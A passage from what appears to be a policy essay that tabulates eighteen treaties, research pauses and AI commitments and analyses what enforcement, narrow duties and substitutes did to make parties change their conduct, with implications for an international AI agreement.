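| INF Treaty | Yes | Rival's inspectors, until 2001 | Rival could rearm | Yes, until Russia built a new missile | The rival state |
| New START | Yes | Rival's inspectors, until 2020 | Rival could stop cooperating | As far as anyone could confirm | The rival state |
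| Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes | OPCW inspectors | Lost votes, sanctions | Yes, except in Syria and a few other places | Legislatures and trade limits |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Yes | None | None set in advance | Not in the Soviet Union | Nobody |
| Berg letter and Asilomar | A precise request, then advice | None | Reputation | Yes | Nobody, then a funder |
| NIH guidelines | Yes | Local committees and NIH | Loss of grants | Yes | A funder |
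| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | A promise | None | Reputation | Apparently | Nobody |
| US curbs on gain-of-function research | Yes, but loose since 2025 | Funding agencies | Loss of funding | Yes | A funder |
| ICANN | Yes | Its compliance office | Loss of accreditation | Yes | A contract |
| Internet Governance Forum | None | None | None | Hard to trace | Nobody |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | The AI Office | Fines, loss of the market | Some signs | A legislature |
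| White House commitments, 2023 | Mostly loose | Outside researchers | Bad publicity | Partly | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes, with self-set limits | Readers of public documents | Bad publicity | Partly | Nobody |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Clearer since December | An auditor the company hires | No set penalty | Too early to tell | Nobody yet |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Loose | Tests "where appropriate" | None known | Too early to tell | Nobody |
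| UN dialogue and panel | None | None | None | No sign yet | Nobody |
| US–China incident channel | Only to set it up | None | None | Too early to tell | Nobody |

Eighteen hand-picked cases, several only months old, can't prove much. But in most of those where conduct clearly changed, someone could take away a grant, an accreditation or market access that the party needed. The two missile treaties relied instead on each side's fear that the other would rearm. Where conduct changed, the duties were also narrow enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, such as a plant making CFC-11.

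Parties that gave something up also tended to have a substitute. DuPont had other chemicals to sell, biologists could switch to weakened bacteria, and the INF Treaty let both countries keep their missiles on ships and aircraft. An AI company in a slowdown could keep selling its existing models, which would be a reasonable substitute until a rival released something better.

Some agreements and forums changed conduct only partly, and for others nobody can tell whether conduct changed. In most of these cases, the parties judged their own compliance, as under the Seoul commitments, or had no obligations to meet, as at the Internet Governance Forum.

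A few cases don't fit. The biologists of 1974 and the flu researchers of 2012 paused their experiments without being forced to, though for about a year at most. Russia and the United States seem to have stayed within New START's limits for years after inspections ended, which is what Downs and colleagues would expect if neither much wanted to exceed them. Syria's government, by contrast, used sarin again despite the inspectors and the threat of air strikes, during a civil war it feared losing.

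The Montreal Protocol is an exception to the finding about large forums, since every country is a member. But only 24 countries and the European Community signed it in 1987. The rest joined a text that a fairly small group had written, under pressure from trade limits that the group had designed. The few countries that control the supply of advanced chips could try to build an AI agreement in the same way. China joined the Montreal Protocol four years late, which did little harm because it used few CFCs at the time, but an AI agreement could not go four years without China.
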